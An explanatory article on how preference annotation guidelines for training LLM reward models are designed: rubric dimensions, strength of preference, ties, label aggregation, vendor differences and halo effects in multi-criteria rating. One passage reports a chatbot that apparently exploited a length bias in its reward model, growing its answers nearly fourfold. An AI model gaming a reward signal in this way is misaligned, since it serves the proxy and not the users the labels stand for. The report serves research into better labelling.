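# Designing human preference annotation guidelines: dimensions, ties and aggregation of labels

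## What a preference label is and how it is used

A preference label is one person's recorded judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and sometimes by how much. Companies and researchers who build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, collect these labels in large numbers. They use them to train models to give answers that people like, to rank rival models, and to check the automated judges that now do much of the comparing. The people who give the labels are called annotators, and the written instructions they follow are called the guideline.

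Preference labels matter most for tasks that have no answer key. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but no program can settle whether a story is engaging or an explanation is clear. People can usually still pick the better of two attempts. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that a core reason the method works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

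### One item from start to finish

In *Lecture 2* of a course based on the book, Lambert illustrates comparison data with the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence". His pair is easy to judge because it sets a proper explanation against a vague brush-off. A closer pair is more instructive. Suppose response A is: "Air scatters blue sunlight more than red, so blue light reaches your eyes from every part of the sky." Response B is: "The sky is blue because of Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short wavelengths far more strongly than long ones, and because our eyes are less sensitive to violet than to blue." Both are true and one sentence long. A is easier to follow, but B names the effect and answers the obvious next question of why the sky isn't violet.

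Projects handle this pair differently. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe the whole process for a dataset of 40,476 items that they built at NVIDIA. Three to five annotators judge each pair independently on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, which forces a choice, though an annotator can declare neither response valid. Each annotator also writes a sentence or two of justification. Annotators may search the web to check facts but may not ask an LLM.

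Suppose five annotators give our sky pair the labels −2, −1, −1, +1 and +2. These are the raw labels, and combining them into one is called aggregation. Wang and colleagues keep the three labels that agree most with each other, average them and round to the nearest integer. Here, those three are −2, −1 and −1. Their average is −1.33, so the final label is −1, which means A is slightly better. The final label doesn't show that two annotators preferred B.

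Suppose only three people had seen the pair and had answered −1, −1 and +1. The average is −0.33, which rounds to zero, so the aggregated label is a tie. None of the three chose a tie, the scale did not offer one, and two of them preferred A. Wang and colleagues publish such items but leave them out when they train a reward model, which learns from preference labels to score any response. They drop an item entirely if any annotator found neither response valid, or if the three closest labels lie more than two points apart.

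### Comparing and rating

The sky example used a pairwise comparison. The alternative is an individual rating, in which the annotator sees one response and scores it alone, say 4 out of 5. A graded comparison also produces a single integer, but that integer, such as −1, describes the pair and has no meaning for either response by itself. A comparison therefore doesn't measure absolute quality, and an annotator could prefer one explanation of the sky even if both were wrong.

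According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, almost everyone trains on comparisons, reduced to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Ratings can also be converted into comparisons. UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, paired the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

Annotators can rank more than two responses at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how annotators for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K*−1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. Comparisons from one ranking are far from independent, and when the team shuffled all the comparisons into one pool, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. The team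 fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

### From labels to scores

Reward models need a rule that links scores to choices, and nearly all of them take it from a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each item a strength *p* greater than zero. The chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the total, *p*<sub>A</sub> / (*p*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>). Writing each strength as *e*<sup>*r*</sup>, where the score *r* can be any number, positive or negative, gives the form in common use:

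$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance of preference. A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores changes none of these predictions, because they depend only on the difference. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the example answers their annotators had written averaged zero.

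The reward model itself is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training shows it a prompt *x*, the chosen response *y*<sub>c</sub> and the rejected response *y*<sub>r</sub>, and adjusts the model to make this loss small, where σ is the function 1/(1+*e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) from the formula above:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the model scores A one point above B, which gives A a 0.73 probability of being preferred. If the label favours A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the label favours B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability the model gave to the other outcome, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Labels that contradict the model therefore change it most, which is how it learns but also why careless labels are harmful.

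The same votes can give the reward model different training targets, depending on how they are aggregated. Suppose ten people label the sky pair, seven preferring A and three preferring B. If all ten labels enter training separately, the average loss on this pair is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(7/3), about 0.85. At that gap, the formula gives A a 70% probability of being preferred, which matches the votes. If the project first reduces the votes to a single "A wins" label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, without reaching a minimum.

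Once trained, the reward model can score millions of new responses without an annotator. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a chatbot to produce responses that earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This relies on the scores predicting annotators' choices as the formula implies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested this at Anthropic by comparing predicted chances with annotators' choices on held-out pairs. Reward models trained only on helpfulness labels were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly under-confident. The paper also reports significant failures once training pushed scores far above the tested range.

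### From responses to whole models

A leaderboard fits the same formula but scores models instead of responses. The best-known example is Arena, which began as an academic project called *Chatbot Arena* (2024). A user types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes before learning which models they were. *VisionArena* (2024), an offshoot for models that also take images as input, describes the fit as a logistic regression. Each vote becomes a row with +1 in the column of the model shown first, −1 in the column of the model shown second and zeros elsewhere, and the fitted coefficients are the scores. The equation does not include the prompt, so a vote about the colour of the sky counts as much as a vote about a tax question.

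Leaderboards use a larger scale, as chess ratings do, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. One point of reward-model score is worth about 174 of these points, by the conversion Bai and colleagues give. A small gap on a leaderboard therefore predicts only a slight advantage. A weekly summary of the rankings, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late November 2026 with 1527 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 22nd place with 1488. With a 39-point gap, the leader should win about 56% of votes between the two.

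The fit also depends on how votes are collected. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that the statistical model assumes an unbiased sample of match-ups and a chain of comparisons linking every language model to every other. Arena picks new and leading models more often. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), describes a reweighting to correct for this and requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed.

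### How the practice developed

The pipeline took its present form in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). The OpenAI team collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them, and then trained a summarizer to score well on that reward model. People preferred its summaries to those of models ten times its size that had learned only by imitation. Separately, annotators rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and the team used those ratings to find out which qualities had improved.

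In an earlier OpenAI project, annotators rewarded one notion of quality while the researchers had another in mind, and the model learned the annotators' version. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving their annotators detailed instructions, a shared chat room for questions and regular feedback. These annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

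Two projects in 2022 extended the method from summaries to general assistants, and they took opposite approaches to the guideline. Ouyang and colleagues screened about 40 contractors and wrote detailed instructions for each task. They told annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so one annotator could correctly give the same pair opposite labels at the two stages. Bai and colleagues did not define "helpful" or "harmful" and let crowdworkers use their own intuitions, hoping that variety would make up for looser control. They collected separate datasets for the two qualities and discarded every comparison marked with the weakest preference strength. The researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, well below the summarization figure. The looser guideline can't explain the whole gap,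 because open conversation is also harder to judge than a short summary.

Later datasets differ in who labelled them. In 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, while NVIDIA's HelpSteer kept human annotators and gave them longer guidelines and a training course. By late 2024, HelpSteer was collecting three to five labels per item. In 2025, HelpSteer3 added people with relevant degrees for science questions, working software engineers for code, and fluent speakers for thirteen languages other than English.

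### Who labels now

In the largest open collections, language models that stand in for human annotators, called LLM judges, now do most of the labelling. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs and trained on 26 million of them. Human annotators worked only in the first stage, which covered about one million pairs. They verified a small "gold" set, using search engines and LLMs as aids but making the final decision themselves. LLM judges labelled a larger "silver" set, with similar gold items as examples. Reward models and LLMs then sorted tens of millions of pairs without human labelling. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels is unknown for the leading commercial models. Many teams new to RLHF skip human data, since a modest contract costs around half a million dollars.

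In 2026, human labels are often used to steer or check a machine's labels. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, includes such a check on training labels from LLM judges. The researchers kept a pair when three judge votes were unanimous and discarded it when they split 2–1. Four people then labelled 50 pairs of each kind. Where the people reached a consensus, it matched 77.4% of the retained labels and 57.9% of the discarded ones. In this small sample, unanimity among the judges was a useful filter, but more than a fifth of the labels that passed it went against the human consensus.

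LLM judges can also show different preference patterns from people. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared the two on long answers with references and found substantially different patterns, with some judges influenced by surface features such as length or the year of a cited work. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether assistants apply a user's stored preferences only when appropriate, first tried LLM labelling but found it inconsistent on cases that depended on context, so it used three human annotators per item instead. Human labels can also be reused, as in *JudgeProfile* (2026), which examines 21 LLM judges against reference labels that include human votes collected years earlier for other purposes.

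There is also still demand for new human labels. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate, despite having the strongest models. According to Lambert, Arena, which relies on human votes, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026. Human labels are now the standard for so many machine-made labels that a flaw in the guideline can spread far beyond the items people labelled.

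### What a guideline has to settle

The sky pair shows how much an instruction to "pick the better response" leaves open. Its author has four decisions to make:

- **Dimensions.** A dimension is one named quality of a response, such as correctness or clarity. A wins on clarity and B on completeness, so the label depends on which qualities count and which comes first.
- **Passes.** Annotators can judge clarity across all the items, then return for completeness in a separate pass, or judge everything about the pair together. Someone who has just admired A's plain wording may go easier on its omissions.
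- **Ties.** An annotator who finds the two explanations equally good needs either permission to record that or an instruction on how to choose anyway.
- **Aggregation.** Five annotators who split three to two can yield a win for A, a tie, a 60% preference or a discarded item.

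## How a rubric defines dimensions, priorities and strength of preference

A rubric defines which qualities count and which take priority. Wang and colleagues published a detailed example in 2025 with HelpSteer3-Preference, a project that involved more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Their rubric is complete enough to apply by hand.

### From flags to a preference

An annotator first decides whether to judge the item at all. The guideline lists eleven flags, and ticking any one ends the work on that item. Some flags are for items outside the annotator's skills, so an annotator on general questions skips anything that needs real programming. Others exclude prompts that the models could not satisfy, such as a request to summarize a web page they couldn't open. The rest remove whole subjects, including medical, legal and financial advice and anything unsafe. The user's purpose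 doesn't matter, so a novelist who asks how a hero could build a makeshift bomb gets the same flag as anyone else. The finished labels therefore contain no evidence about what makes a good answer to such questions, and a reward model that later scores those answers has to extrapolate.

Next, the annotator rates each response from 1 to 5 on five axes, which is the project's word for dimensions:

| Axis | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
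|---|---|---|
| Correctness/completeness | Everything is wrong, or the response attempts the wrong task | Nothing false and nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence/clarity | Incomprehensible or irrelevant | Clear and self-consistent throughout |
| Simple/complex language | A child under six could follow it | Only someone with deep expertise could follow it |
| Succinct/verbose | Nothing beyond what the prompt requested | Particularly long or detailed for the prompt |
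| Helpfulness/overall | Not useful | Fully in the spirit of the request |

Only correctness, coherence and helpfulness measure quality. The language and length axes describe the response, so a score of 5 on either is no better than a 1.

Every point on each scale has a description. A correctness score of 4 allows a small omission but no misleading statement, so a response with even a minor invented fact can score at most 3. Annotators judge length relative to the prompt, so a bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while a "yes" that restates the question and adds reasons is verbose.

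Checkboxes record the type of fault, which a score alone doesn't show. There are five under correctness, such as missing information and unwarranted refusal, and seven under coherence, such as repetition and contradiction. Some have additional rules. For example, if a response lists only three Spanish victories in football's European Championship, omitting the one in July 2024, the annotator ticks the "outdated" box but lowers the correctness score only if the response fails to give the date of its knowledge.

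Annotators then justify each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, without mentioning the other response. They choose a preference only after that, and explain it in a further 10 to 50 words that must open with a set phrase naming the better response. The project's previous guideline, used in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), gave little guidance on form, and 7.6% of the explanations never stated which response was better.

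Written reasons let a reviewer see whether an annotator followed the rubric, but they have been less useful as training material. In the 2024 experiments, a model trained to write the full explanation scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, while the same model trained only to name the winner scored 90.0.

### Charging each fault once

An annotator who dislikes a padded answer could punish it for poor clarity and then punish it again for length. The guideline prevents this by assigning each fault to one axis:

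- Padding and irrelevant detail count against coherence.
- An answer so short that it leaves out something important loses points for completeness.
- A bulleted list where the user asked for a table breaks an instruction, so it counts against correctness. Other formatting faults count against coherence.
- An answer too technical for an average adult loses points for coherence, but a childishly simple answer to a request for PhD-level detail loses them for correctness.

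Under these rules, annotators may use the length and language axes only to separate responses that are equal on everything else, so these axes rarely affect the preference.

Double counting is harder to avoid with the overall helpfulness score, because that score summarizes the other axes. When a response to a Chinese prompt is in English, the annotator takes two points off coherence. If it is in Japanese, the annotator takes off four, since the user probably reads English but may not read Japanese. In both cases the annotator also lowers helpfulness. This does no harm if the annotator bases the preference on helpfulness alone, but an annotator who compares helpfulness and then adds the difference in coherence counts the same fault twice.

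### Which quality wins

The guideline puts the axes in this order when they conflict:

1. Helpfulness/overall
2. Correctness/completeness, with instruction following ahead of factual accuracy
3. Coherence/clarity
4. Length
5. Complexity of language

The first entry in the order already includes the others, so the order doesn't show an annotator how much clarity can make up for an error when choosing a helpfulness score. It is most useful when two responses have the same helpfulness score. In their 2024 guideline, Wang and colleagues ranked instruction following, correctness, formatting and clarity, with no overall entry at the top, and told annotators to favour the higher entry in any trade-off. That rule is firmer, but an annotator who applied it strictly could let a small factual error outweigh a badly muddled explanation.

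Within correctness, annotators weigh the impact of errors and don't count them. The 2025 guideline illustrates this with the question "Who won the Euro 2024". One response answers that Spain won on July 13th in Munich, and the other that England won on July 14th in Berlin. Spain won, on July 14th in Berlin. The Spain response contains two mistakes and the England response only one, but the user asked about the winner, so the Spain response ranks higher. (The published text attributes both error counts to Response 1, a slip that could confuse a new annotator.)

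The example shows which response is preferred but not how strongly. "Much better" requires one response to be entirely correct, and the Spain response isn't. The closest match is "better", which applies when one response is misleading and the other is completely wrong.

Our sky pair is less clear-cut. An annotator might well give both explanations a 5 for helpfulness, and correctness doesn't separate them either. Under clarity, the guideline favours answers that are easier to understand, which points to A, and answers that add relevant explanation, which points to B. An annotator who can't decide then uses the rubric's last tie-break, which favours the shorter response, and records A as slightly better.

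### How much better

The guideline defines preference strength twice, once by the gap between the two helpfulness scores and once in words:

| Label | Gap in helpfulness | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0 to 1 | A minor difference, or a matter of taste |
| Better | 1 to 2 | Both correct, but one significantly clearer |
| Much better | 2 or more | One follows all the instructions and the other doesn't |

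The ranges overlap, since a gap of 1 fits both "slightly better" and "better", and a gap of 2 fits both "better" and "much better". The numeric and verbal definitions can also conflict. Suppose one response does everything the user asked and scores 5, while the other misses one small request and scores 4. An annotator could defend any of the three labels, because the gap of 1 makes the first response "slightly better" or "better", but the verbal definition makes it "much better" as the only one that follows all the instructions.

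This affects training because the strength can enter the loss. Wang and colleagues introduced a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that multiplies the usual formula by the strength *m*, which is 1, 2 or 3:

$$\mathcal{L} = -m\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 for "slightly better", 0.63 for "better" and 0.94 for "much better". A "much better" label therefore has the same effect as three copies of a "slightly better" one. This weighted loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, against 91.5 for the ordinary loss, so the strength labels carried useful information. The HelpSteer3 reward models also use the weighted loss.

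The numerical rule has some support in the earlier data. The 2024 guideline did not link strength of preference to helpfulness scores, yet the two had a correlation of 0.90. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time, which is a good reason for "slightly better" to start at a gap of zero. However, strong preferences mostly occurred when the gap was 3 or 4. The 2025 rule allows "much better" from a gap of 2, so the same words may now describe a smaller difference.

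### Where the labels depart from the rubric

The rubric gives length almost no role, but the preferred responses are longer. Wang and colleagues found that they were longer by 8.7% for general prompts, 10.6% for science, 19.4% for code and 3.6% for languages other than English. Almost a third of the written explanations contain a word about length or detail, such as "concise" or "thorough". Some of the preference for longer responses is legitimate, since an answer may be longer because it is more complete.

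Training magnified the difference. When the team trained a chatbot against a reward model built from the general, science and code labels, the chatbot's average response on one benchmark grew from 1,828 to 6,920 characters. The team suspects that the chatbot exploited a preference for length in the labels. Although annotators were told to disregard length, the reward model evidently still learned to reward it.

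Instructions that annotators follow can also have side effects. For code, the guideline also covered whether a program has enough explanatory comments and follows an established style. A reward model trained only on the code labels scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, which tests only whether solutions are correct, while a model trained only on the science labels scored 66.7%. The code model did best of all, at 94.0%, on pairs from another test in which the correct response was also longer or more heavily formatted. Wang and colleagues think the added style instructions explain both results. Their prompts and annotators also differed between subsets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions, but it suggests that each added dimension reduces the influence of the others.

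### Leaving quality undefined

Bai and colleagues went to the opposite extreme in 2022 and left "helpful" and "harmful" undefined in their instruction. Such an instruction is quick to write and doesn't impose the researchers' priorities. But nobody can tell from a label which quality the annotator based it on, and a reviewer has no written standard for calling a label wrong.

An open instruction still makes sense when the purpose is to learn what users want. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how people want an assistant to use what it remembers about them. Participants picked the answer they would rather receive. The instructions avoided suggesting that more personalization is better, because that would have decided the result in advance. The researchers removed 151 of 972 judgements (16%) for incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks and other irregularities.

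Ten participants repeated some of their judgements three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" labels were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. The sample was small and there was no comparison group with a detailed rubric, so we can't tell whether the open wording caused the inconsistency. The results do show that the same person's slight preference may not last three days.

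### A rubric for every prompt

A general rubric can ask whether an answer is complete, but it can't list what a complete answer to a particular legal question contains. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, had people with legal training write a separate rubric for each query, working from a reference answer. One query asks what a government bureau should do if a company doesn't pay a fine on time. Its rubric has three points:

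- The bureau must send a written demand that gives the amount, the method of payment and the deadline.
- It must add 3% of the fine per day, up to the amount of the original fine.
- If the company neither challenges the decision nor complies, the bureau must apply to a court within three months after the time for a challenge runs out.

The preferred response gives the 3% rate and the cap but omits the three-month limit. The rejected one mentions only "a specified proportion". A layperson could find both persuasive, but the rubric lets an annotator check the difference.

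Huang and colleagues first used a program or a language model to score many responses against the rubric. They then selected pairs with a clear gap in score, and one of five master's students in law judged each pair. The students applied the rubric first, but if the responses were otherwise close, they could decide based on a serious professional error. They could also report a faulty rubric. The team kept a pair only if the student agreed with the automatic scores. This left 1,331 pairs after 560 hours of checking, or about 25 minutes per pair kept. The team does not report the share of pairs it discarded.

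Having a language model write the rubrics would be much cheaper, but it did not reliably help. When five LLM judges wrote a rubric for each query before comparing the responses, three improved by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 0.9 and Kimi K2.5 lost 8.8. The authors think this is probably because the models wrote generic criteria, such as clarity and completeness, and missed the specific legal points. Giving the judges the reference answer helped far more, raising GPT-5.2 from 80.5% to 88.7%. Part of that gain is to be expected, because the rubrics behind the labels came from the same reference answers.

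### Criteria that annotators write themselves

Annotators can also choose the dimensions. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to cover text, images, video, audio and 3D objects, which share few qualities. An annotator looks at a pair, writes one or more criteria as full sentences, and labels the pair separately under each. For a question about finding a neighbour's wifi password, one criterion is that the response should strongly discourage unethical behaviour and avoid suggesting anything illegal. Text prompts had 2.7 criteria per pair on average, and image-generation prompts had 7.6.

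Each label then has its own definition of "better", and the winner of a pair can change with the criterion. Researchers can therefore test whether a judge applies the given criterion or defaults to its usual preference. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, was 26% less accurate when the two conflicted than when they agreed.

Jin and colleagues removed 38% of their items, 23% because the criteria were too vague or too specific and 15% because the annotators disagreed about the winner. This happened even though the annotators were three PhD students who co-wrote the paper. By comparison, the HelpSteer team discarded 10% of its 2024 items for wide disagreement, and a further 22% averaged out to a tie. Free-form criteria also have no common order of priority, so a project that needs one overall preference per pair must still decide how to combine them.

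### Two vendors and two patterns of strength

Annotators who share a rubric may still use its words differently. Two companies managed the annotators for HelpSteer3: Scale AI handled general, science and code prompts, and Translated handled prompts in the remaining languages. Both used the same guideline, apart from a few rules specific to each subset. Wang and colleagues found that Scale AI's final labels have two peaks, near "better" on each side of the scale. Translated's labels have a single peak at zero, so slight preferences and averaged ties are the most common.

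The authors offer two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgements. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, making the responses closer in quality. These prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared before April 2023.

Other details in the two papers suggest that neither explanation is enough on its own. Scale AI also managed the 2024 annotation for Wang and colleagues, and those labels have a single central peak, so its training would have to have changed between the two projects. The code prompts also came from ShareGPT, but their labels have two peaks. The new rule about helpfulness gaps could have pushed Scale AI's labels away from the centre, though Translated's annotators had the same rule. Some of the peak at zero may also come from averaging labels that disagreed,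 since agreement was lowest in the multilingual subset. Because the vendors labelled different prompts, the data aren't enough to determine the cause. A few hundred pairs labelled by both vendors would have helped considerably.

If one vendor uses "better" where the other uses "slightly better", the strength-weighted loss gives the first vendor's labels twice as much weight for the same difference in quality.

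### Training and calibration

Annotators learn what "slightly" means from examples and corrections as well as from definitions, so the examples need as much care as the rules. The 2024 guideline illustrates "slightly better" with a pair of answers on photosynthesis, where the winner has better formatting and additional facts. Its example of "better" is a pair on renewable energy, where the winner also has additional information, and the model explanation is only that one "could consider" it the better response. An annotator who studied both examples would have trouble telling the two levels apart.

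The usual remedy is a pilot. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes pilots in which several annotators label the same documents, the project measures their agreement, and the guideline writers revise the passages that caused confusion. Annotators who join later practise on items with known "gold" answers. If agreement stays low, the paper recommends revising the guideline rather than retraining the annotators. One advantage is that the next vendor also receives the revision, whereas a correction given in a training session reaches only the people who attended.

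Projects also calibrate through selection. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, the team chose its annotators from 70 applicants, partly by how closely their ratings matched gold answers and how clearly they justified those ratings. Everyone chosen then completed a compulsory calibration phase before annotation began. A calibration test that checks only the winner would miss the kind of difference seen between the HelpSteer3 vendors, because two annotators can choose the same winners but give different strengths of preference. The gold answers therefore need strengths too, and the project has to compare how often each annotator uses each level.

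Rules about which tools annotators may use also affect the labels. Liu and colleagues allowed LLM help, which HelpSteer3 banned, and later relabelled their gold set under different conditions. People without LLM tools matched the original labels 81% of the time on objective tasks and 76% on subjective ones. With LLM help, agreement was 87% and 77%, and it rose to 93% and 84% when the system also retrieved similar labelled examples. The advantage is mostly on objective tasks, where there are facts to look up. The test also favours the assisted conditions, because the people who produced the original labels had LLM help too.

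Giving annotators the same assistance can also inflate their agreement. On long drafting tasks, Huang and colleagues showed annotators the automatic scorer's reasoning because the documents were hard to compare unaided. In a small double-blind check, pairs of annotators agreed on 96% of these items, compared with 65% to 76% on the other four types of task. The higher agreement may reflect clearer drafting rubrics, but the annotators had also read the same machine-written argument before judging.

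## One dimension per pass or all dimensions together

Once a rubric names several dimensions, its author has to decide when annotators will judge each one. Suppose the rubric for our sky pair asks which explanation is more correct, which is more complete and which is clearer. A project can arrange those questions in four ways:

- In separate passes, an annotator judges every pair in the batch for correctness, then returns to the first pair and goes through the whole batch again for completeness, and once more for clarity.
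- With separate screens, the annotator answers all three questions about one pair before seeing the next, but each question has its own screen.
- In a combined pass, a single screen shows the pair and all three questions.
- With different annotators, one person judges only correctness, another only completeness and a third only clarity.

The HelpSteer3 annotators judged all dimensions in one pass. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, suspect that most projects put everything on one screen because that takes the fewest clicks. Ramakrishna, Gupta and Narayanan (2020), in *Joint Multi-Dimensional Model for Global and Time-Series Annotations*, write that judging everything at once can reduce the annotator's mental load and may improve accuracy. The main argument against a combined pass is that the answer to one question can influence the answer to the next.

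### Halo and anchoring

The halo effect, described by the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920, is the influence of one quality, or of a general impression, on the ratings of other qualities. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) distinguishes two forms. In the first, a striking quality raises or lowers the ratings of the others. In the second, the annotator forms an overall opinion of the text and scores every quality close to that opinion.

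The two forms of halo effect distort scores differently. Suppose an annotator would give an explanation 5 for correctness, 4 for completeness and 3 for clarity if each were the only question. The average is 4. If a general impression pulls each score halfway to that average, the scores become 4.5, 4 and 3.5, and the average stays at 4. If correctness is the striking quality and pulls the other two scores halfway towards its own, the scores become 5, 4.5 and 4, and the average rises to 4.5. Both forms hide a response's weak points, but the second can also change which response wins overall.

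A high correlation between two dimensions doesn't prove halo. Someone who understands light scattering will probably explain it both correctly and clearly, so scores for correctness and clarity should correlate somewhat even without halo. To detect halo, researchers need a comparison, such as ratings of the same texts by people who judged one dimension at a time.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number or example one has already seen. An annotator who has just typed "5" for correctness may start from 5 when rating completeness and adjust too little. In a combined pass, halo and anchoring both make the scores for different dimensions more similar, so the two effects are hard to tell apart.

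Separating the questions keeps the answer about clarity from becoming the starting point for the answer about completeness. But the annotator still reads the whole response, and graceful wording can make an explanation seem more complete even when the annotator is judging only completeness.

### Rating five qualities separately and together

Ito and Kashima tested directly for a halo effect. They paid people on Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site, to write short texts, and collected 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles for a job application at an advertising agency. Workers on the same site then rated each text from 1 to 5 on coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality.

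In the separate condition, each task showed one text and one question. The researchers released the tasks for each quality on a different day to make workers less likely to carry an opinion from one quality to the next. In the combined condition, each task showed one text with all five questions in shuffled order. Every text received 100 ratings per quality in the separate condition. In the combined condition, each profile also received 100, but each review received only 74.

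| | Reviews, separate | Reviews, combined | Profiles, separate | Profiles, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.64 | 3.64 | 3.43 | 3.45 |
| Variance across qualities (same worker, same text) | 0.538 | 0.338 | 0.558 | 0.404 |
| Variance across texts (same worker, same quality) | 0.947 | 0.744 | 1.019 | 0.907 |

The averages hardly changed, but a worker's five scores for one text were closer together in the combined condition, with 37% lower variance for reviews and 28% lower for profiles. Ito and Kashima take this as confirmation of a halo effect.

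Those percentages are larger than the change in any one score, because variance is based on squared distances from the average. If a general impression caused the whole drop, it would have pulled each review score about 21% of the way towards the worker's average, and each profile score about 15%. For example, a review whose readability was two points below its general level would have scored about 0.4 points too high on readability.

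The combined design also cost half as much. Workers earned $0.02 for each separate rating, or $0.10 for a full set of five, and $0.05 for a combined task covering all five.

### Other reasons for the lower variance

Spreading the separate tasks over several days solved one problem but created another, because people's strictness and attention vary from day to day. Five scores given on five different days would therefore differ more from one another than five scores given in one sitting, even if there were no halo effect.

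Even a small amount of this noise could matter. If one in five separate ratings moved up or down by a point at random, the expected variance across qualities would rise by 0.2, which is the whole difference for reviews. That much inconsistency is plausible, since about a third of people's repeated choices changed after three days in the study of personalized assistants described earlier.

Another of Ito and Kashima's results fits both explanations. The average score a worker gave a text varied more in the combined condition than in the separate one (standard deviations of 0.91 versus 0.85 for reviews and 0.96 versus 0.90 for profiles). General impressions could cause this by moving all five scores together. Daily noise could also cause it, since averaging over five days cancels some of that noise, which averaging within one sitting can't do.

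Workers in the combined condition also chose the middle scores, 3 and 4, more often, perhaps because people who face five questions at once avoid the ends of the scale. That habit alone can't explain why the scores for different qualities moved closer together. It would shrink both variances in the table by about the same share, but the variance across texts fell by only 21% and 11%.

A rating from a separate task counts toward the variance across qualities only if the same worker also rated that text on another quality. Those workers chose to come back for a second task, and they may differ from people who completed a combined task once. The two conditions also shared 137 review raters and 262 profile raters. Ito and Kashima write in one place that the combined tasks came last and in another that they came first, so we can't tell which condition could have influenced ratings in the other.

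The experiment makes some halo likely, but 37% and 28% are probably overestimates. In a stronger version, some workers would answer the same question about the same text on two different days. The disagreement between their answers would measure the daily noise, which the researchers could subtract.

### Correcting for halo afterwards

A project that has already collected combined ratings can try to remove the halo with statistics. Ito and Kashima start from a basic model in which a score is the sum of four things: the text's general quality *t*, the worker's leniency *b*, the text's strength or weakness on that particular quality *q*, and how generously people score that quality in general *c*, plus random noise. They then add a personal impression μ, which one worker has of one text and which affects all five scores:

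$$x_{ij}^{(m)} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_{ij}+q_i^{(m)}+c^{(m)},\ \text{noise}\big), \qquad \mu_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(t_i+b_j,\ 1)$$

Here *x* is the score that worker *j* gives text *i* on quality *m*. If a worker gives a text a 5 on all five qualities, the basic model treats the scores as five independent pieces of evidence that the text is good. The extended model can attribute them to one favourable impression, so it gives them less weight. A second change is to assume that a worker's scores for a text are equally noisy on all five qualities.

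Ito and Kashima tested the models on samples of five to ten workers from the combined condition. They estimated each text's quality from those workers' scores and correlated the resulting ranking with the average scores from the separate condition. For reviews, the model with both changes estimated general quality better than the basic model at every group size. With ten workers, its correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.31 for the basic model.

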